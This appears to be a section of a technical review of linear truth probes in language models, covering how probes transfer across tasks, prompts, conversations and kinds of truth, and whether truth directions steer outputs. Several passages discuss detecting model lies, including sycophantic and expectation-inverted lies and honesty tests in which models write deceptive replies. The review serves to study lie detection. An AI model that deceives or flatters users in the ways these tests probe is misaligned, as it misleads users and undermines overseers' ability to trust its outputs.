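A probe trained on the two-city task may also learn the wrong feature. Poulis and colleagues point out that a model can solve the task by checking that both cities are in the stated country, without counting. More matches make a two-city statement more likely to be true, but in a five-city list extra matches can make it false. If all five cities are in Spain, for example, "exactly 2" is wrong. A probe that detects matches would therefore fail on longer lists even if the model also had a general truth direction,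 just as a probe for the association between a city and its country fails on negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues varied the number of cities in the list. Probes trained and tested on the same task detected truth from the activations almost perfectly with two cities, but their accuracy dropped sharply with three. Adding a fourth or fifth city made little further difference. This suggests that the need to count matters more than the number of cities, although longer lists also make longer sentences.

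Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. A probe trained on one-operation equations worked well on new one-operation equations, much less well on equations with two operations, and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two-operation equations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation ones. Poor transfer is not the only problem here, since with one of the prompts that asked about correctness, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59.

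That result doesn't rule out that the model can check the equations. Poulis and colleagues used linear probes on the final token, which could have missed information stored nonlinearly or at other tokens, and they didn't compare the probes with the model's answers. The results in the false equations were also off by only 1 to 10. Spotting such errors requires an exact calculation, whereas a rough idea of geography is often enough to reject a false statement about a city.

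The shares of variance in the table don't measure how well a direction separates true from false statements, which depends on the spread along the direction itself. The direction for one-operation equations accounted for only 1.0% of the variance but separated true from false well. The direction for two-city counting accounted for 3.3% and separated them almost perfectly.

Truth probes for simple facts worked in early to middle layers, but those for arithmetic and longer lists worked only in later layers. A researcher who chose a layer using simple facts could therefore miss a truth signal for equations.

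### From bare statements to questions

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that ask the model to judge the statement, putting "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost orthogonal in some layers. Probes fitted to bare statements transferred inconsistently to the question prompt. Their performance dropped sharply in certain layers for single facts and their negations, and dropped substantially across layers for counting.

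A series of controls helps to locate the cause:

- Replacing the final colon with a full stop barely changed the direction.
- Removing "Answer" but keeping the question gave a direction close to the one for bare statements.
- Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with an unrelated sentence, such as "Green table running bright", also turned the direction, though less than the question did.

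The direction seems to depend heavily on whether the probe reads a position where the model is about to answer. Directions from differently worded questions were very similar, even when some questions asked for "true" or "false" and others for "yes" or "no", so they don't seem to depend on which answer word the model is about to produce.

Asking about correctness also improved some kinds of transfer. With bare statements, a probe trained on one-operation equations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, negated facts and conjunctions at layer 25, while a probe trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly. With three different questions about correctness, the two probes averaged 1.0 and 0.96, respectively. The prompts with unrelated sentences did not improve transfer in this way. A question can therefore make the truth directions for different tasks more similar to each other,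 even though it makes them less similar to the direction for bare statements.

The question's benefit depended on the model and the task. In the two Gemma models that Poulis and colleagues tested, the question mainly helped transfer from counting to simple facts. It didn't fix transfer in the other direction, from simple facts to longer lists, in any of their four models.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it read a question followed by an answer. For multiple-choice questions, they used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and gave the model either the correct option or a wrong one. For short answers, they used trivia questions and had the model write 20 answers to each, so this test measures whether a direction for the truth of statements can also detect whether a model's own answers are correct.

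The probes transferred to both kinds of question. They generally ranked answers better when the prompt included worked examples, and on MMLU, giving wrong answers in three of the five examples made almost no difference. The probes seemed to respond to the final question and answer, with the earlier ones serving as context.

More surprisingly, probes trained on MMLU generally had lower AUROCs on held-out MMLU questions than the probes trained on simple statements. One possible reason is that MMLU includes many questions the model can't answer. If the model's activations don't represent the correct answers to these questions, their labels would add noise to the training data. Simple statements may give a cleaner estimate of the direction despite their different format.

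Bao and colleagues also measured calibration, which matters when a user needs a probability as well as a ranking. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Worked examples often improved the AUROC without improving calibration. The one clear exception was the support vector machine on trivia questions. This probe also had the best overall ranking and calibration, possibly because of an extra step that converts its scores into probabilities.

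One test used the support vector machine to filter the model's trivia answers, 55.29% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of all the answers, and 64.06% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore kept 93% of the correct answers but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones. It accepted far more answers than were correct, as happens when a shift raises every score. A higher threshold would reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

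### Typos, unusual word order and translation

A truth direction can fail on reworded text because it no longer matches how the activations represent truth, or because truth can no longer be read linearly from them. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the second possibility by retraining their probes after every change to the text. They tested ten models on four datasets, using typos, extra punctuation, negation, unusual word order, and translation into French or Spanish.

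Perplexity was used to measure how unusual the altered text was. It is higher when a model predicts the tokens less well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements. Typos, extra punctuation and unusual word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to the increase in perplexity. Translation lowered it more sharply, even though perplexity barely changed.

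Negation affected neither perplexity nor the retrained nonlinear probe. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated statements came from their trained probe, not from the model's representation of truth. This counts against Bao and colleagues' view that the model causes such failures.

Haller and colleagues interpret the other declines as evidence that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar wording. But some changes to the text may remove information as well as make it unusual. A typo in the name of a small town can make the town impossible to identify, and an automatic translation can change a statement's meaning. Even a robust representation of truth could not recover the original label in such cases.

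The probes had higher AUROCs on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, but their performance fell at a similar rate as the text became more unusual. Larger models weren't consistently more robust. Among the models compared on simple statements, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct showed the steepest decline with nonlinear probes, although larger models were slightly more robust when asked directly whether a statement was true.

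### Falsehoods earlier in a conversation

In the role-play test of TTPD, Bürger and colleagues stopped each reply at the end of its first sentence, so any lie was close to the token they probed. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) tests conversations that continue after the lie. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used 5,202 true and false statements to write short conversations in three formats, each ending with an assistant's true or false claim. They made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the claim.

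In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations but poorly to the longer ones. TTPD failed similarly. Training on short conversations instead of statements didn't help, so the main problem was where the claim appeared, not the conversational format.

A simple shift in the scores can't explain this failure, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations for each topic and format. The final token may no longer carry information about the earlier claim, or it may carry it in a different direction. Both explanations fit Marks and Tegmark's finding that a claim's truth value appears at the end of the claim. A probe at the end of the small talk doesn't read that position.

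Transfer from short conversations to long ones improved greatly when every conversation, in both training and testing, ended with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained lies. A control phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, but less. The shared ending therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and directing the model back to truth seems to account for the rest.

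The phrase slightly reduced transfer between some of the short formats, though average performance across formats still improved. It also changes what the probe measures, because the model may work out whether a claim is true only when the phrase prompts it to. A probe used without the phrase tests whether the model represents truth while generating text about something else. This difference may not matter to someone checking a finished conversation, but a probe used with the phrase can't show that the model represented a claim as false when it wrote it.

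### How added context changes the truth vector

Text placed before a claim can also change the direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth vectors with and without a passage of background information in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The passages included fact-checking articles, film synopses and legal bills. For each statement, they told the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another. They took the activations from just before the model began to write, and subtracted those for the false response from those for the true one.

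The vectors with and without a passage were nearly at right angles in early layers, and the angle between them narrowed in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, it was smallest at around layer 15. In later layers, the angle stayed about the same for most datasets but grew for some, including those with passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Contradictory passages turned the vector more than passages that agreed with what the model had learned.

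These angles reflect more than the rotation of a general truth direction. Each vector also includes the difference between being told to support and being told to refute, which could make the vectors with and without a passage look more alike. Details of the individual statement could make them look less alike. For example, if the two vectors share a common part and each also has an unrelated part of the same length, the angle between them is 60 degrees even though the common part hasn't rotated. Averaging the vectors over many statements before measuring the angle would reduce the unrelated parts.

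A passage often made the vector longer too. Adarsh and colleagues measured this by dividing the vector's squared length with the passage by its squared length without it. In the final layer of the Llama model, this ratio was significantly above 1 in seven of eight datasets and reached 1.34, which means the vector was about 16% longer. Results for the other models were mixed, and the ratio fell as low as 0.85 in Mistral. A longer vector makes truth easier to detect only if the spread of the activations along it doesn't grow by as much.

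Relevant passages changed the vector differently from random text. In the two larger models, relevant passages about political claims turned the vector 12 to 21 degrees further than random text did. In the two smaller models, relevance mostly affected the vector's length. The legal passages were an exception in several comparisons, possibly because they were difficult for the models.

A probe can still work when the vector changes, as long as enough of the new vector lies along the probe's old direction. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on questions about a passage and summaries of news articles. The probes transferred to both, and worked examples generally improved the AUROC. The evidence from summaries is weaker because the true and false summaries came from different collections, so a probe could have partly detected differences in how they were written.

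## Transfer to unseen topics, tasks and kinds of truth

A truth direction learned on some topics usually works on others. When Bürger and colleagues left one topic out of training, an ordinary probe still classified about 94% of that topic's statements correctly. Changing the task or the kind of truth is a harder test, and three studies of it reach conclusions that seem incompatible.

| Study | What the labels describe | Contexts | Conclusion |
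|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Seven question-answering and maths datasets | Each task has its own truth direction |
| Orgad and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Ten datasets, from trivia to film reviews | Probes transfer mainly between tasks that need similar skills |
| Ying and colleagues | Mostly whether a supplied statement is true | Five kinds of truth, two kinds of lie, three honesty tests | Probes transfer well between kinds of truth, but not to the two kinds of lie |

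### Seven tasks, seven directions

Azizian and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their datasets covered general knowledge (Natural Questions and SimpleQA, plus TriviaQA and SQuAD with a passage to read), biology (BioASQ) and maths word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the token that ends the model's answer. Their main results come from Qwen's last layer, and the other models, layers and token positions gave similar results.

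Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. Most other transfers failed, especially to and from biology and maths. The cosine between two probes was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Azizian and colleagues describe the pairs below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 indicates considerable overlap, because two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

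They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the coordinates with nonzero weights were the same, compared with over 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. But when several coordinates carry the same signal, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences in the data can decide which, so two probes can read the same signal from different coordinates. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a case like this in Gemma 3 4B. Sparse probes for three question-answering datasets used only partly overlapping sets of neurons, yet they transferred in all six directions. The TriviaQA probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ, the dataset that had been isolated in Qwen.

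Training on a mix of tasks did not help much. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and so did a more flexible classifier that could send different inputs to different sub-probes. Azizian and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the six other tasks' probes, with weights chosen using labels from the seventh task. This fell short too, and they conclude that the missing direction lies outside the span of the other six. However, the best weights for a probe depend on the noise in a task as well as on the effect of truth on the activations, so the missing part could be whatever cancels the noise specific to the seventh task.

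When they trained a single probe on all seven tasks, it performed close to the task-specific probes, and the sum of the seven separate probes did about as well. They take this as further evidence that the probes are orthogonal, reasoning that overlapping probes would have interfered with each other. But probes that point in similar directions reinforce each other when added, and only opposed probes cancel, so the result mainly shows that few of the seven were strongly opposed.

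Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because activations from different tasks form separate clusters. In the additive model, these clusters are differences between the context means, which don't affect the AUROC, so they can't explain why a probe trained on one task ranks another task's answers badly. The clusters could still have harmed the mixtures if some tasks had many more correct answers than others.

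Whatever the cause, the probes made many errors on tasks they weren't trained on. With an ordinary threshold, probes trained on six tasks accepted 52% of the correct answers on the seventh and 34% of the wrong ones. A more cautious method of setting the threshold lowered these rates to 24% and 9%.

### Tasks that need similar skills

Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Their ten datasets included trivia, maths, film reviews, logical inference between sentences, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They probed the last token of the answer itself. The probes worked well when trained and tested on the same dataset, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.97 for Mistral-7b-instruct.

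Orgad and colleagues scored transfer between datasets by the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so that a reversed signal would also count. Most transfers scored above 0.5, but this measure can't fall below 0.5. A probe that ranks answers in reverse also gets the same score as one that ranks them correctly. The results therefore show whether a dataset's direction contains any information about another dataset's labels, but not whether it could serve as a detector on that dataset.

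Orgad and colleagues then compared each transferred probe with a baseline that needs no probe, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, so a low one suggests the model is unsure of its answer. Transferred probes rarely beat this baseline. Most exceptions were transfers within factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles) or within common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and the inference task). They conclude that models encode truthfulness in many skill-specific ways.

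The baseline explains part of this pattern. For Mistral-7b-instruct, it had an AUROC of 0.53 on Winobias, 0.48 on Winogrande and 0.54 on inference, the three lowest values among the ten datasets. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.65 would count as a success on any of these three but as a failure on HotpotQA, where the baseline was 0.77. The factual group is better evidence that similar skills help transfer, because its baselines were between 0.74 and 0.77 and some probes still beat them.

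A larger test suggests that probes transfer moderately better between tasks that need the same type of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed states during step-by-step reasoning on 25 tasks. Transfer was above chance for 587 of the 600 ordered pairs of tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks that need the same type of reasoning and 0.65 between tasks that need different types. Transfer between arithmetic and most other types was weaker, with average AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.63 in both directions.

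### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The data of Ying and colleagues covers five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** A triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** Water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** a judgement that a described action is or isn't wrong.

Each of the first four sets has about 1,200 statements, half of them true, which the researchers presented as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The ethical set has about 4,000 examples from an existing dataset. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes for each of the five kinds transferred well to the others. For example, a probe for definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical truth. The probes also worked on some of the existing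 honesty tests, in which the model writes its own deceptive replies.

However, the AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. With training and testing reversed, a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

The AUROC of 0.28 overstates the failure, because true statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted data. If the labels instead recorded whether each statement was literally true, the same probe would have the opposite direction and its AUROC on ordinary statements would be 0.72. A direction for literal truth therefore partly transfers when the prompt changes.

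Relabelling does not improve transfer to the expectation-inverted data, where the AUROC would only change from 0.55 to 0.45. If ordinary truth probes detected only literal truth, their AUROC under the original labels would be close to 0. They may also respond to whether a statement fits what the user asked for, and the two responses may cancel out. But in the simplest version of that explanation, with equal noise in both contexts, the AUROC should be near 0.5 for transfer in both directions. The inverted dataset is also small, with about 600 statements, so the probe trained on it may be noisy.

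Results on sycophantic lies are harder to attribute to agreement or question difficulty. Llama-3.3-70B switched from its original answer to the one the expert user preferred in only 8.5% of cases. Ying and colleagues paired each of these replies with the model's reply to a prompt that had the same question and biography, but in which the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both replies and the question is the same, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement or difficulty.

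The researchers repeated the test using only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. The sycophantic replies were then false and the paired ones true, so the label matched the truth of the reply. Transfer was about as poor as before. These replies still differ from the other data in that they name an option by its letter. Unlike "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", "The best answer is (D)" can't be judged true or false without the list of options earlier in the prompt.

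### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

Azizian and colleagues argue partly from the angles between probes, but probes with very different weights can still give similar scores. To see why, choose coordinates in which the activations are uncorrelated, and let λ_i be the variance along coordinate i. For two probes with weights a_i and b_i, the ordinary cosine is

Σ a_i b_i / √(Σ a_i² · Σ b_i²)

while the correlation between their scores is

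Σ λ_i a_i b_i / √(Σ λ_i a_i² · Σ λ_i b_i²)

The second expression is the covariance-weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues (also called Mahalanobis cosine similarity), written out by coordinate. The weight on a coordinate that barely varies has almost no effect on the scores, but it counts as much as any other weight in the ordinary cosine.

Suppose there are two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probe A has weights (1, 1) and probe B has weights (1, −1).

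| Activation | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 0.1) | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| (3, −0.1) | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| (−7, 0.1) | −6.9 | −7.1 |

The probes have an ordinary cosine of 0, but they rank the activations identically and have a weighted cosine of 0.9998. Ordinary cosine can also overstate similarity. Probes with weights (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.92 but a weighted cosine of −0.995, so they rank most examples in opposite orders.

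With thousands of dimensions, the ordinary cosine between two probes can be low even when they detect exactly the same feature. For example, two probes might have identical weights on 100 coordinates that vary and unrelated random weights on 8,000 that hardly vary. If the random part of each probe is three times as long as the shared part, the ordinary cosine is about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, although the scores are almost identical. Real probes can easily acquire such random weights. Discriminant analysis divides by the variance, so a small accidental difference between the classes along a coordinate that hardly varies can become a large weight. Weakly penalised logistic regression behaves similarly.

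Too few examples can also lower the cosine. If two estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.4 with it, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.16. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed differences in means from 50 or fewer questions per dataset in *Correctness Is a Direction*, so this may apply to their results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, their directions for science questions (ARC), biology questions and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) all had cosines below 0.16 with one another. These cosines gave little indication of which transfer would succeed. Using the ARC direction to pick answers to the biology questions raised accuracy by 20 points over picking the most probable answer. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction added only 5 points, compared with about 42 for TruthfulQA's own direction.

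### Explaining transfer without predicting it

In Azizian and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe transferred, so it explained about 35% of the variation. In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine explained 56% and the weighted cosine explained 98%.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show mathematically why the fit is so close. If the transferred probe's scores are normally distributed and separate true from false in the new domain by s standard deviations, its AUROC is Φ(s/√2). They compare this probe with a reference probe fitted to the new domain, which, as noted earlier, almost reproduces the labels. The weighted cosine between the two probes is therefore nearly the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels.

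To calculate that correlation, scale the scores so that their standard deviation within each class is 1. The class averages then lie s/2 on either side of the midpoint. This gives a covariance of s/2 with labels of ±1 and a total variance of 1 + s²/4, so the correlation is

(s/2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s / √(4 + s²)

Both this quantity and the AUROC flatten out at similar rates as s grows. Plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line with a slope of 1/√π.

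| Separation, s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that the relationship also holds for concepts other than truth, such as the gender of a text's author. Across these concepts, three models and several layers, the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The weighted cosine's figure fell to 79% when the probes were differences in means, because these can be far from the best classifier for their own domain.

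The weighted cosine can't predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because the reference probe requires labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method such as CCS, but that would work only if CCS found truth in the new domain rather than some other consistent feature.

### How much of the conflict remains

The weighted cosine undermines the claim that low ordinary cosines show separate representations of truth. But Azizian and colleagues also measured transfer AUROCs, which were poor for many pairs of tasks, and that result doesn't depend on how the angles are measured.

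Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the labels, because a correctness probe trained on trivia can succeed by detecting missing knowledge. Such a probe would work on other trivia but fail on maths, where wrong answers often come from calculation errors. Both studies of correctness show roughly this pattern. The statements in Ying and colleagues' data are mostly basic facts that the model probably knows, so missing knowledge is a much less useful cue there.

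Transfer can also fail when researchers supply the answers, so labels can't explain every failure. Cho and colleagues supplied the answers for five question datasets, and probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others.

The studies also differ in how similar their contexts are. Four of Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth use the same prompt, are about one sentence long, and had both their true and false versions written by the same language model. The tasks in the correctness studies vary in all three respects, and some include a passage to read. Good transfer from definitions to fiction is evidence that a direction works across subject matter, but the direction could still depend on the shared format.

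Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on three datasets in each of three models. Within a dataset, the Llama probes were on average 18.9 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label, and on the other datasets they were still 15.2 points more accurate. The Gemma and Qwen probes lost their entire advantage over this baseline on the other datasets. Some of these losses may have been caused by shifts in the probes' scores between datasets, since accuracy was measured at a fixed threshold.

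Some failures are too severe for a shifted threshold to explain. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons in five models and found that most failed in new subject areas. Some had AUROCs below 0.5, so neuron activity that predicted a wrong answer in one area predicted a right one in another. The classifiers did transfer somewhat between legal and scientific questions.

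### Sycophantic lies before and after chat training

Among the domains Ying and colleagues studied, probes still fail most clearly on sycophantic lies, and part of this failure seems to arise after pretraining. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, tested them on sycophantic lies, and compared chat models with their base models. Developers turn a base model into a chat model through post-training, further training that teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

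| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat | Separation, base | Separation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The last two columns convert each AUROC into the number of standard deviations between the class averages, assuming normally distributed scores. By this measure, the probes lost more than half their power to detect sycophantic lies. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also transferred less well to the other statements in the chat models, and the directions were less similar. A third, smaller Llama model showed the same pattern.

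Ying and colleagues suggest that this change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They compared finished models, so their evidence doesn't show which part of post-training moved the directions or whether the move affects behaviour. The two Qwen pairs showed the effect only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Post-training also can't fully explain the weak transfer, since the base models' AUROC of 0.74 was already far below the near-perfect transfer between definitional and empirical truth.

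## Whether a direction that classifies everywhere also steers everywhere

Transfer tests compare a direction's scores with labels without changing the model's output, so a direction can pass them in every context and still have no influence on what the model writes. Steering with the direction tests for that influence directly.

For small changes, the output depends roughly linearly on the activation. Let β_c·h be, up to a constant, the model's preference for one answer over another in context c, such as its score for "TRUE" minus its score for "FALSE". Adding au to the activation changes this preference by a(β_c·u). Two different conditions therefore apply to u:

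- It classifies in context c if u·(g + s_c) is positive and large compared with the noise.
- It steers in context c if β_c·u is positive.

How well a direction classifies statements as true or false depends on how truth changes the activation, while how well it steers the model depends on how later layers use the activation. A direction is causally general only if the same intervention along it has the expected effect in each context, including those that the researcher did not use to find it.

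### How classification and steering come apart

A direction may track information that the activation contains but later layers don't use for the output in question. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma that tracks whether an earlier gain or loss had been cashed in. The direction still classified prompts correctly outside its training set, but adding it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

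Steering can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". Difference in means separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding the direction for invented names made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

A probe may also read a sum of features when the model uses only some of them. Suppose that truth adds 1 to both coordinates of an activation and falsehood subtracts 1, with a noise variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The output depends only on the first coordinate, so β is (1, 0). Difference in means gives the direction (1, 1), and discriminant analysis gives (1, 10). Both directions have AUROCs above 0.99, but a step of length one changes the output by 0.71 along the difference-in-means direction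 and by 0.10 along the discriminant direction.

The third possibility matters most for a general direction. In the earlier example, the effect of truth is (1, 2) in context A and (1, −2) in context B, so g is (1, 0). If the output depends on the first coordinate in both contexts, g steers both. If instead β is (0, 1) in A and (0, −1) in B, g still classifies in both contexts but steers neither. A's own direction, (1, 2), then steers A correctly and B in reverse.

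Belrose's result about difference in means implies that if β is the same in every context and his conditions hold in each, β has a positive dot product with every context's difference in means, and therefore with their average. If the averaged direction fails to steer, that would be evidence that the model uses the activation differently in different contexts, or that its output is not linear in the activation.

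Classification can succeed where steering fails, and the reverse also happens. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could recover the count from final-layer activations, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. Swapping some middle-layer activations did change the answer, even though probes recovered little from them.

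### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark tested steering on statements about Spanish vocabulary, using directions derived from other data. Each prompt contained two labelled statements, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They added each direction to the activations to make false statements look true, and subtracted it to make true statements look false. They did this at the third statement's last token and full stop, over a range of layers ending at layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B.

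They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

(D_false, steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, if D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, an intervention that raises D for false statements to 0.37 has an effect of 0.77. The formula for true statements swaps the two groups.

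Each cell below gives the effect of turning false into true, then true into false.

| Training data | Estimator | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| | Difference in means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31, 0.73 | 0.55, 0.96 |
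| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| | Difference in means | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08, 0.17 | 0.57, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
| | Difference in means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

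In the 13B model, directions found by difference in means steered far better than those found by logistic regression, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark conclude that difference in means finds directions more involved in the model's output.

Part of the gap probably comes from the length of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give the same probe score as the average true statement. For a probe direction w, this vector is the projection of the difference in means, δ, onto w. Difference in means therefore adds all of δ, while logistic regression adds a vector whose length is that of δ multiplied by the cosine between w and δ. With a cosine of 0.2, the logistic regression vector would be one fifth as long as δ.

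At equal length, the estimators seem to differ less. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared them on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a small step of fixed length affects the output, counting any change. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more influence than linear probes, and probes had 38% more than random directions. Shafran and Geva then restricted the probes to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive. Median steering scores rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So ordinary probes put weight on parts of the activation that help to classify but have little effect on the output.

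In the 70B model, the gap between estimators almost disappears. Averaged over the four true/false training sets, difference in means has effects of 0.68 and 0.97, compared with 0.58 and 0.99 for logistic regression. In the 13B model, difference in means has effects of 0.65 and 0.80, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 for logistic regression. The two directions may be closer together in the larger model. The effect may also be saturated, because a better direction can change little once an intervention has turned "TRUE" into a confident "FALSE".

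### Why likely text steers

The oddest row of the table is the one for likely text. These probes classified truth poorly overall, yet their difference-in-means direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark leave this open but suggest that the choice of test statements may explain it. The test statements were in Spanish, and the "likely" probes classified them well because truth and text probability almost coincide in them. They did not try to steer with the direction on the datasets where it classified poorly.

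This weakens the other results too, because all the test statements were affirmative, so a component that reverses under negation could have helped to steer them. The number comparisons suggest that it did. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data improved classification of the Spanish statements but reduced the effects of the difference-in-means direction in the 13B model from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. If the output responds linearly, this drop means that the reversing component s, which the added statements cancel out, had been helping to steer the Spanish statements.

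The experiments show that directions found using statements about cities and numbers can steer statements on a new topic, but not that one direction steers both affirmative and negated statements. Repeating the experiments on negated Spanish statements, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, would be a much harder test.

### A general direction that lowers accuracy

Ying and colleagues compared general and domain-specific directions directly. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. Each correct answer had a wrong partner of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure was

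log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and its change when they added −2 times a direction to the output of layer 15's feed-forward part.

They tested one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones, all from the stratified projection method described earlier. The domain-specific directions raised the measure by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. With natural logarithms, these changes correspond to a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the ratio of the two probabilities. The changes were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11 for the top tenth of questions) and minimal where it favoured the wrong answer.

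Effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable, whereas the general direction made both answers more probable and raised the probability of the wrong one more.

Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones affect the output. General directions would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. The example with β = (0, 1) and (0, −1) shows that this is possible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it.

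The general direction can't be a sum of the 14 particular directions the experiment tested, because those are all orthogonal to it by construction, and a nonzero vector can't be a sum of vectors orthogonal to it. It could still be a sum of the original, unprojected domain directions, but the experiment didn't compare it with those.

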